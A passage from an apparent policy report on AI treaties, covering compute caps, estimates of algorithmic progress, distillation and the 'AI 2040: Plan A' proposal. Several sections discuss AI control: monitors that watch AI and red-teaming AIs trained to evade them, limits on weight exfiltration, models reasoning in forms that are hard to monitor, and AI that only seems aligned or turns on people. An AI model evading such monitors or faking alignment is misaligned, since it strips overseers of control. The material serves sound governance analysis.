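How capable AI can be under a compute cap also depends on training methods, which keep improving, and on whether models trained before the treaty began stay in use. The most capable AI that anyone could lawfully use would be either the best of those earlier models, with the improvements the treaty allows, or the best new model trained under the cap, whichever was better.

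If a treaty like MIRI's draft took effect today, with its cap of 10^24 FLOP and its research ban, existing models would start far ahead of new ones trained under the cap. For some years, permitted capability would stay near its level at signature and rise only as people found better ways to use the existing models. Meanwhile, new models would catch up as training methods improved. Once they overtook the old ones, permitted capability would rise as fast as training methods improved.

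### What existing models could still gain

Under a compute cap, AI would start from a higher level of capability than the public can see. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives data on the company's models since 2023, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model is markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

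People could also make existing models more useful without building new ones. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes three things that go into a working system. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, gives it knowledge. Later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. A cap on training wouldn't restrict the software, so anyone could still give an old model better tools or have copies of it check its work.

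Users can also devote more computing to each run of a model (inference). Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often give better answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out in January 2025 that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. Companies have since increased pretraining again, but they continue to use reasoning.

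The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. Two more years at that pace would multiply it by about 21. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and MIRI's draft would probably slow it further by restricting research on better chips.

Giving a model 21 times the computing does not make it 21 times as able. Repeated attempts help a lot when a test can confirm that one of them worked, as with a software bug, but much less when the model makes the same mistake every time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on most of its measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests these limits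 as one possible explanation.

Some models may also be better than others at turning extra output into better answers. METR researchers proposed this in a research note on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If they are right, training partly determines how much an old model can gain from more inference, and an owner who wanted larger gains would have to train it again.

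MIRI's draft permits some further training of existing models, up to 10^23 FLOP per run. This could matter a great deal, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on two measures. The first, pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and does not depend on reinforcement learning. The second is a capability index that puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

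| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than either, but scored 12 points lower than o3. Outsiders don't know how much compute OpenAI used for o3's reinforcement learning, so they can't tell whether a run of 10^23 FLOP could have produced a similar gain. If it could, existing models would keep becoming more capable through lawful training after the treaty was signed.

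### The catch-up calculation

New models are the other source of permitted capability. Researchers compare them with old ones using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods and data since a reference date, here the day the treaty takes effect.

If the cap is C and the yearly gain is g, a training run at the cap has an effective compute of C × g^t after t years. For example, if C is 10^24 FLOP and g is 3, a model trained at the cap after one year would match one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of the reference date. A model trained at the cap after two years would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP using those methods.

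New models catch up with an existing model of compute R when C × g^t equals R. Solving for t gives

t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take 5 × 10^26 FLOP as an illustrative figure for the best existing model. That is 500 times the cap. Multiplying by three gives 243 after five years and 729 after six, so catching up takes between five and six years, and the formula gives 5.7.

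| Yearly gain (g) | What it assumes | Years to match 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Years to match 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | A research ban mostly works | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | Methods improve at about their past rate | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | AI does much of the research, at about twice the past pace | 2.7 | 2.0 |

At a gain of 1.3, progress continues slowly under a research ban because some people break it in secret and others stumble on improvements during permitted work. Four years under the ban produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. A gain of 3 would fit a treaty that capped compute but did little to limit research. If AI systems doubled that pace, each year would bring two ordinary years of progress, a ninefold gain, close to the 10 in the table. The estimates in *The Closing Window* go as high as 60, at which new models would catch up in about 18 months.

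The table includes 10^26 FLOP because the best existing models may have used less compute than most people assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, and that some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* also reports that Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers' models to start at 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, in 2025.

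At a threefold gain, a fivefold lower R brings the catch-up date forward by only about a year and a half. Cutting the cap tenfold delays the date by two years at that rate, by one year at a tenfold gain, and by almost nine years if the research ban mostly works. A low cap and a research ban therefore reinforce each other.

The wait is shorter for models nearer the cap. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the same amount as the invented model Heron. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, developers could lawfully train an equally capable model from scratch after about a year and a half. If it improves 1.3-fold a year, they would have to wait six years.

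The formula is less useful after the catch-up date. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a run at the cap would have an effective compute of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 100 times the reference model's. Nobody has trained such a model, so nobody knows what it could do. Past progress is hard to measure for a similar reason. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image classification but warned that this might strongly understate progress. Researchers can only measure reductions in the compute a task needs once some model can do it, and the work that first made the task possible may have contributed far more to progress.

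### How fast training methods improve

Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the remaining improvement to better methods and data. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The estimate of algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on estimating the effect of compute correctly.

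The best-known estimate, a threefold gain each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which put the transformer's one-off contribution at 7.2-fold.

A treaty with a research ban would be very vulnerable to another discovery of that size. At a yearly gain of 1.3-fold, a single 7.2-fold improvement equals seven and a half years of progress, so it would cut the 24-year wait to about 16 years. At a threefold yearly gain, it would save less than two years. The more the ban slows ordinary progress, the more important it is that it also prevents rare breakthroughs.

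Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better model designs separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold.

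The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, new models would take about ten years to match the illustrative reference model. But Patel and Han's largest runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that MIRI's cap would allow. They think careful data selection may help large models less, because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Companies may also have private methods that work better than the public ones.

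If data matters this much, a research ban becomes harder to draft. Collecting and filtering text might count as one of the training methods that MIRI's draft restricts, but it also resembles the ordinary work of a search engine or a library. AI systems could also do much of this work. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data were the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. But the amount of text on the internet is limited, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can make up for a shortage.

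### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these calculations assume that a better method helps a small training run by the same factor as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. It found that developers who kept increasing their compute gained efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands, while those who kept their compute small gained at a rate much closer to that of hardware improvement. If that rate is a doubling every two years, the traditional pace of computer chips, g would be about 1.4, and new models would need about 18 years to catch up, even without a research ban.

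A cap could also make good methods harder to find. An innovation that depends on scale may show little benefit in a small experiment, so a laboratory limited to 10^24 FLOP might discard an idea that would have greatly improved a larger run. The paper concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the usual assumption, in which capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. It then considers an extreme alternative:

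capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Suppose a treaty holds T at 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, whereas the usual assumption would give a capability of 10,000. In this case, a compute cap would fix the maximum capability, and even a burst of automated research could not raise it without more compute.

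The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the real world is like this. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute kept growing. Under a cap, every developer would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at 10^24 FLOP. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a similar worry that, if only pretraining were limited, laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

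*Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that grow with scale and concluded that they were negligible. It tested whether newer methods changed the rate at which performance improves as models and datasets grow. A version of its statistical model that allowed only this kind of progress fitted the data about as badly as versions with no algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* nevertheless treats the 2025 result as conclusive evidence against the usual assumption.

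The later finding probably deserves more weight as a description of the past, but it is a weaker guide to the future because the field has not yet worked for years under a fixed limit. The cap of 10^24 FLOP is also about a third of the compute DeepSeek-V3 needed to come near the state of the art, so many methods that fail in small experiments would presumably work at that scale.

### What OpenAI's loss data imply

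In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own computer code. The loss is given as log-perplexity, which Raschka explains is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token about a 40% chance, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it about 47%.

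The decline became much steeper in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The second rate is 7.1 times the first, though Techkoll reports a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so it doesn't establish that g has risen sevenfold. Raschka would still like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. A company can lower its loss by using more compute without improving its methods, or it can improve its methods and keep its loss flat by training with less compute. Nobody can separate these effects without knowing how much compute each model used.

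Even the combined effect is very uncertain, because nobody knows how low loss can go. Some text is unpredictable, so there must be a floor above zero, as OpenAI points out. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. One year's fall at the new rate, from 0.8 to 0.644, then takes about a 22-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.2, and nearly a 2,000-fold increase if it is 0.5. Dividing that increase by the growth in training compute would give g.

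OpenAI attributes the steep decline mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. *gw's Shortform*, by a LessWrong user (gw, 2026), gives a similar but less dramatic account. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, and a company leader then described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, progress that would have been spread across the flat and steep periods was delayed and arrived in the steep one. METR's two rates average to a fall of roughly 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022, only about twice the earlier rate.

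The capability indexes also suggest less than a sevenfold acceleration. Techkoll reports that two of them, from Epoch AI and METR, show no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The METR researchers' idea about extra output would help explain this. OpenAI's earlier models may have improved mainly by making better use of long answers, and its recent ones mainly through better pretraining, while the indexes rose steadily. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in between must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

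Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is milder and less clear than OpenAI's. METR warns against comparing the two directly because the companies measured loss on different text.

METR separately found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If training methods under a cap sped up by the same factors from a threefold gain, the 5.7-year wait would shrink to between 1.9 and 4.4 years.

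That step may not be justified. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have had a one-time speedup from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the doubling is poor evidence that AI is speeding up research.

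McCandlish's disclosure is harder to discount. If Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, much of its progress must have come from better methods and data. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI takes on more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. OpenAI thinks it conceivable that a rapid series of pretraining advances could begin as soon as 2027. So a gain well above threefold a year is a serious possibility under a treaty that leaves research unrestricted, although the loss data cannot confirm it. The only grounds for a figure as low as 1.3 are the finding that small developers gain less and the hope that a ban would work.

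Governments could narrow this range fairly easily. Microsoft measured one of its models on OpenAI's dataset and reported a loss of 0.819, so companies can produce comparable figures when they cooperate. If developers reported these losses along with training compute, inspectors could calculate the gain in pretraining directly from how much compute it took to reach a given loss each year. They would still need other tests for reinforcement learning.

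### Learning from stronger models

If a treaty spares existing models, developers could use them to train new ones with less compute. In this method, called distillation, a strong model writes answers, explanations or worked solutions, and a developer trains a weaker model on them. The weaker model needs less training because it learns from carefully chosen examples instead of extracting the same skill from raw text. The strong model can have been trained with far more compute than the cap allows, because the developer only runs it.

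Distillation could add a one-time gain to steady yearly progress. Suppose it made a capped run as effective as one with five times the compute, and nothing else changed. The gap to the illustrative reference model would fall from 500-fold to 100-fold. This would shorten the time needed to close the gap by about a year and a half at a threefold yearly gain, or by about six years under a research ban that holds the yearly gain to 1.3. The fivefold figure is invented, and developers already distil their models, so past estimates of g may include some of the benefit.

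The gains from distillation are probably limited, because a model that learns by copying another has no obvious way to surpass it at the copied skills. Distillation would therefore help new models approach the best existing ones much more than it would help them surpass them. That would still change what a treaty permits, because a capability that only a few companies could offer when it was signed might, a few years later, be available in small models that anyone could train.

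Aguirre's rule also counts the stronger model's compute. The rule is clear, but inspectors would have to trace where the training text came from, which is hard because the internet already contains a great deal of writing by AI. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could refuse to approve distillation in the runs they monitor. But a small group using less than 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, so it could distil a lawful model on its own computers without telling anyone.

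## AI 2040: Plan A, a treaty that permits very capable AI

A treaty to prevent loss of control could still let AI become far more capable than it is now. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, proposes a US-China deal that would allow AI as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession by the mid-2030s, but delay superintelligence until about 2040. MIRI's draft instead relies on a low compute cap to keep AI close to its level when the treaty is signed.

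The six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Both worked on AI 2027, an earlier scenario in which a race to superintelligence ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think its development can be slowed until the world is ready. They present their preferred course, Plan A, as a year-by-year story because they believe most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

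Plan A is a recommendation. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo said the authors put the chance of governments adopting it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. But they do mean their description of the deal's effects, such as economic growth, to be a prediction. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes how this mix of recommendation and prediction confused many readers. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, explains one of its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*: the American government makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart the US when they have reason to.

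### The deal

In the story, the US and China reach their agreement in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. They want to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster with little human involvement. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for full automation is the end of 2028, so a deal in 2029 might come too late, or start from much stronger AI than the story assumes.

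The two governments would first take control of the chips. They could order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors would find most of the chips already in use through sales records and the huge power demand of large data centres. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that they could trace 98.5% of the chips. Each country would then move its chips to registered data centres, where the other country could send auditors. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo thinks it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

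hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of events. Countries declare their computing power and everyone stops training new models for a while. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the authors call total research transparency. Companies publish their training code and methods, along with logs of what their training data centres do. They keep the model weights secret, and they serve customers from separate data centres.

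*Total research transparency would be nice* describes research transparency as the main way governments would decide what to regulate. Each country would supervise its own companies, and other countries could see the research and object to anything that looked dangerous. Published methods would also help weaker companies catch up. The plan is for dozens of companies in many countries to reach a similar level, so that no company or government controls the only powerful AI.

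If rivals can immediately copy a new method, companies have less reason to race to develop one, but also less reason to pay for safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, therefore suggests large subsidies for research on alignment, which means getting AI to reliably do what people intend.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates from Plan A's figures that the plan would let the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A favors making AI more capable with extra chips rather than better methods, because inspectors can guard chips but methods leak.

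Extra chips also let developers choose designs that are less efficient but easier to supervise. People can check what today's reasoning models are planning by reading the steps they write out. A model that reasoned in internal numbers instead might be five times as efficient (Kokotajlo's hypothetical figure) but much harder to monitor. With enough computing power, countries could ban such models and still reach the same capability.

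All this computing power would be dangerous if the deal collapsed, because an intelligence explosion would run much faster on it. Each side would therefore build its new data centres within easy reach of its rival. American ones would go in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal failed, the US would move to seize the data centres in Canada, and China would destroy them to prevent that. In Mongolia, China would move to seize the data centres and the US would destroy them. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them coded permission to run, and Chinese chips would depend on the US in the same way.

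AI 2040: Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips, based on what it had before the deal, so if the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly where they started.

### How capable AI could become

The two countries would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. The table shows how the ceiling moves in the story, based on Kokotajlo's and Alexander's accounts.

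| Period | Most capable AI allowed | What people must show first |
|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | Existing models, while training stops | Nothing, since these models are already in use |
| Early 2030s | New models under a rising ceiling | Each side can check the other's chips and research |
| Mid-2030s | AI at the level of top human experts | The AI could not escape or do great harm even if it tried |
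| About 2040 | Superintelligence | A method of alignment that will still work on superintelligence |

In the early 2030s, AI would improve at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. It would reach expert level after several years instead of one, and then stop improving. Kokotajlo describes this AI as equal to a top human expert in basically every profession, but not substantially better. It would also be cheaper and faster than a human.

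The argument that such AI is safe enough to build rests mainly on control, meaning security that should work even if the AI is hostile. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the AI did and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers would train some AIs to get past the monitors, then fix the weaknesses these AIs found. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible for human-level AI because human experts can still judge whether its work is correct. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why AI has to stop improving at this point.

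During the halt, researchers would vary the AI's training, observe how its behaviour changed, and study its internal workings. Kokotajlo expects this to produce AI with a strong aversion to lying, and a good scientific explanation of how that aversion arose. Nobody could yet prove that the AI would stay honest in new situations, but people could trust it enough to put perhaps a billion copies to work on alignment, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a human. The copies would look for designs that allow such a proof. If they found none, governments could keep the ceiling where it was indefinitely.

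Alexander describes a further step before superintelligence. Around 2040, once people were very sure that AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders kept making everyday policy. The AI could then overrule a president on nuclear weapons, so a treaty meant to prevent loss of control would end with people deliberately giving up some control, perhaps permanently.

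The level permitted in the mid-2030s is also far above several red lines that scientists have proposed. An AI with the skills of every top expert could almost certainly copy itself and carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The Beijing statement would forbid it just for being able to carry out such attacks. Plan A would allow it inside a guarded data centre and would instead restrict what people do with it, especially in AI research. In the story, the versions released to the public are supposed to be bad at such research.

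That restriction has to hold because governments would have very little time to negotiate another deal if this one broke down in, say, 2036. hardlyworking1 quotes a supplement in which AI goes from top-expert level to superintelligence in two months if nobody slows it down.

### Why the economy would still change beyond recognition

In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. *Plan A by AI 2040*, an outside review, reports that US growth then stays a little above 80% a year through 2039. Seven years at that rate would make the economy more than 60 times as large, compared with 18% larger at the 2025 US growth rate of about 2.4%.

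"AI 2040: Plan A" derives the growth from the number of workers. Once AI can do everything a person can, each additional AI adds a worker. The human workforce grows by a few per cent a year at most, but factories could double the number of AI workers once or twice a year by making more chips and robots. The AI workers would do only desk jobs at first, then physical ones as robots became common.

The effect starts small and then becomes very large. Suppose there are 100 human workers and one AI worker, all equally productive, and the number of AI workers doubles twice a year. Output grows by 3% in the first year, 12% in the second, 41% in the third and 117% in the fourth. By the start of the sixth year, AI workers outnumber humans ten to one, and output grows by about 273% that year, close to the 300% growth in the number of AI workers.

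Governments in the story find this alarming and hold growth to about one doubling a year by limiting chip and robot production and making companies buy permits. In 2032 the US limit is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The permits fund a "citizens' dividend" that replaces lost wages. Accounts of its size differ, with the review giving $45,000 in 2032 and Alexander giving $25,000 per person in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

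These figures assume that AI replaces people in nearly every job, that companies adopt it quickly, and that factories build robots very fast without running short of energy or materials. Any of these assumptions could easily be wrong. Economists expect far less, even supposing extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. In a survey reported in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), they forecast that in this scenario growth would be 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults still in the labour force. One reason they gave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is that the gains would spread slowly and unevenly.

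The outside reviewer guesses that growth would be 30% to 60% a year, between the authors' figure and the economists'. Even at 30%, the economy would double in under three years, so the argument that society would be transformed holds at growth rates below the authors' figure, but only if growth is still far above what the economists expect.

AI 2040: Plan A attributes the growth to the number of AI workers, which would keep rising while capability stood still, so the growth also doesn't depend on AI escaping control. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved beyond its present level, the next 20 years would bring a change as large as the internet, because people have barely begun to use the models they have. Under Plan A, he expects most people to be much richer but to find the social changes bewildering and frightening. A treaty could therefore completely prevent loss of control while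 most people lost their jobs.

### Would both governments sign it and keep to it?

"AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that China will want the deal because it is behind, and a race would probably leave it far weaker than the US, while the deal would enforce a tie. The paper argues that most Americans should want the deal too, since it protects them from AI that nobody controls and from a few companies that control too much. It predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

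*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* disputes the argument about China. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, power plants and much else. A rising country with those strengths may not believe it needs an extremely intrusive treaty to avoid ruin. A Plan A co-author agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but replied that the US would have more. That is fair, but it means the two governments might want the deal at different times.

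The same critic's main complaint is that Plan A explains how each side could wreck the other's data centres but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the story, training practices are banned when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe. International agreements usually include dispute procedures so that countries don't have to settle every disagreement by a test of strength. Without one, a government cannot know what AI the treaty will permit in five years, and it might well refuse to sign. The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would already be a big improvement on the present.

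Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each country holds back because the other would retaliate. China would likewise leave American data centres alone even if the US cheated, because the US would destroy China's in return. The attacks would have to include chip factories and robots, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by the late 2030s these would make up most of the physical economy. Cheating would also be harder to recognise than a missile launch, which shows up on radar. Governments might have to rely on experts who disagreed with each other.

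They would also have to act fast. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that basis, Davidson calculates that the chips added after 2030 would make an explosion starting in 2033 run 25 times as fast as one starting in 2030, and one starting in 2040 about 600 times as fast. Progress that would take a year with a 2030 start would take two weeks with a 2033 start and less than a day with a 2040 start.

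Davidson would rather freeze the supply of chips at first and let methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built. But AI would then improve through new methods, which may be harder to supervise and easier to steal.

The outside reviewer is not convinced that a faster intelligence explosion is much more dangerous. How much people know about alignment when it begins may matter more, and they would know more after several years of the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights* takes the danger seriously, and warns that extra computing power could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all unless countries prepare to destroy that computing power. One of its authors puts the chance that such a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%.

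### Cheaper methods and hidden projects

Inspectors can watch large data centres, but a small laboratory might find a way to build dangerous AI without one. Even ordinary progress would eventually make this possible. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in ten years, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week.

Total research transparency would help hidden projects in one respect, since anyone could read the published methods. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that hidden projects could use 38% of all the progress made under the deal, compared with 7% if companies guarded their methods as closely as possible.

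The authors reply that the deal would slow the search for better methods, because of regulation and because companies could no longer profit from keeping such methods secret. Much past progress has also helped large training runs more than small ones. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that need little computing power have been rare, and asks why Plan A would make them more common. But a single one might be enough to undermine the deal. Alexander concedes that no deal of this kind could work once a university's computers could train dangerous AI, so governments have only a few decades to finish what they want to do.

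A government could also cheat. One author estimates that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and a secret American one might manage about the same. Alexander reports that even with 1.5%, a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. *Five counterintuitive insights* still puts the risk at around 20% that a hidden project overtakes those under the deal, or forces them to speed up to stay ahead.

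### Control of chips as a means of surveillance

If nearly all chips are in inspected data centres, governments could read what people ask AI to do there. The critic who doubted that China would sign objects that taps on the data centres' optical cables would give officials physical access to this text. The authors expect most of the economy to run on AI, so the text would include business plans, political strategy and private conversations. People couldn't avoid this exposure by running a strong new model on their own machines, because Plan A bans companies from releasing the weights of advanced models.

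The plan sets aside some computing power for companies that keep no record of what customers ask, but the critic thinks it is far too little. Worldwide, computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips would carry the full guarantee, 100 million would carry a partial one, and up to 100 billion would carry none. The full guarantee would therefore cover about one-millionth of the total. Governments would also face no penalty for dropping the guarantee.

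A Plan A author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a full shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. The author added that Plan A would still work acceptably with much more private use and without the ban on releasing weights. This large concession suggests that the plan's harshest parts are not essential. Another commenter asked why the governments in charge would choose the version with privacy when they could just as easily choose the one without it. The author conceded that they might switch, but thought the same was true of the other plans.

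Some defenders think little would change, since the US government can already demand records of AI conversations from companies. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the government currently needs good reason to suspect wrongdoing before it can demand them. With direct access to the hardware, officials could read the conversations without giving a reason.

### Whether expert-level AI is already too dangerous

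Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future anyone has spelled out, but doubts that it would work as written. Soares expects alignment researchers working with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the correct answer is probably that modern methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, and that people that far into the plan would be unlikely to accept it. Soares thinks the best hope is that Plan A produces evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to shut down AI development.

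As Kokotajlo understands it, MIRI thinks things would go wrong even before AI reached expert level, because decision-makers would approve a design that only seemed aligned. Plan A's authors share part of this worry, and according to hardlyworking1, they are most concerned about a harmful design getting through all the safeguards. Other critics doubt that expert-level AI would help enough to justify the risk, because alignment research isn't short of the skills AI is best at.

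AI 2040: Plan A mainly replies that a full shutdown would not last. It says even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and the race would then resume with little new knowledge about alignment. An agreement that allows stronger AI produces that knowledge sooner, and the dividend gives voters a reason to support it. hardlyworking1 quotes the paper's test for choosing between the two, which is that people should prefer a shutdown if they think a deal would be stable and that stronger AI would add little to safety, and Plan A if they think the opposite. Soares and the paper disagree mostly about how much stronger AI would add to safety, on which there is little evidence because nobody has yet had expert-level AI to work with.

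*Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50% under a crude slowdown based on compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. Kokotajlo is less confident and sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted Plan A, comparing this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone".

Whether that is worth accepting depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, so for him 15% is a great improvement. Davidson considers a case in which the risk of extinction without a deal is only 10%, because a shortage of computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion anyway. Someone who believes that could reasonably conclude that Plan A would increase the danger.

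## Treaties that set or change the limit after signature

Governments that cannot agree on how capable AI should be could still agree on who will decide later and what evidence they will use. Alternatively, they could set a limit now and agree on the conditions for raising it. Plan A does some of both, since its ceiling rises in steps as people meet certain conditions. Either way, governments postpone the hardest question, and whoever answers it will largely determine which AI is lawful.

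### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) set out its provisions.

Developers could legally cross the treaty's training compute threshold, but they would then have to let government AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, examine the model at intervals during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would set no ceiling on capability, so the permitted level would depend on which models the institutes were willing to pass.

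The institutes would also choose the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues propose no figure, and the earlier treaty proposals they reviewed start regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports above 10^26 FLOP. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, so a treaty with the same threshold would not have covered them. The institutes would have to keep revising the threshold as training methods improved, perhaps as often as every couple of months.

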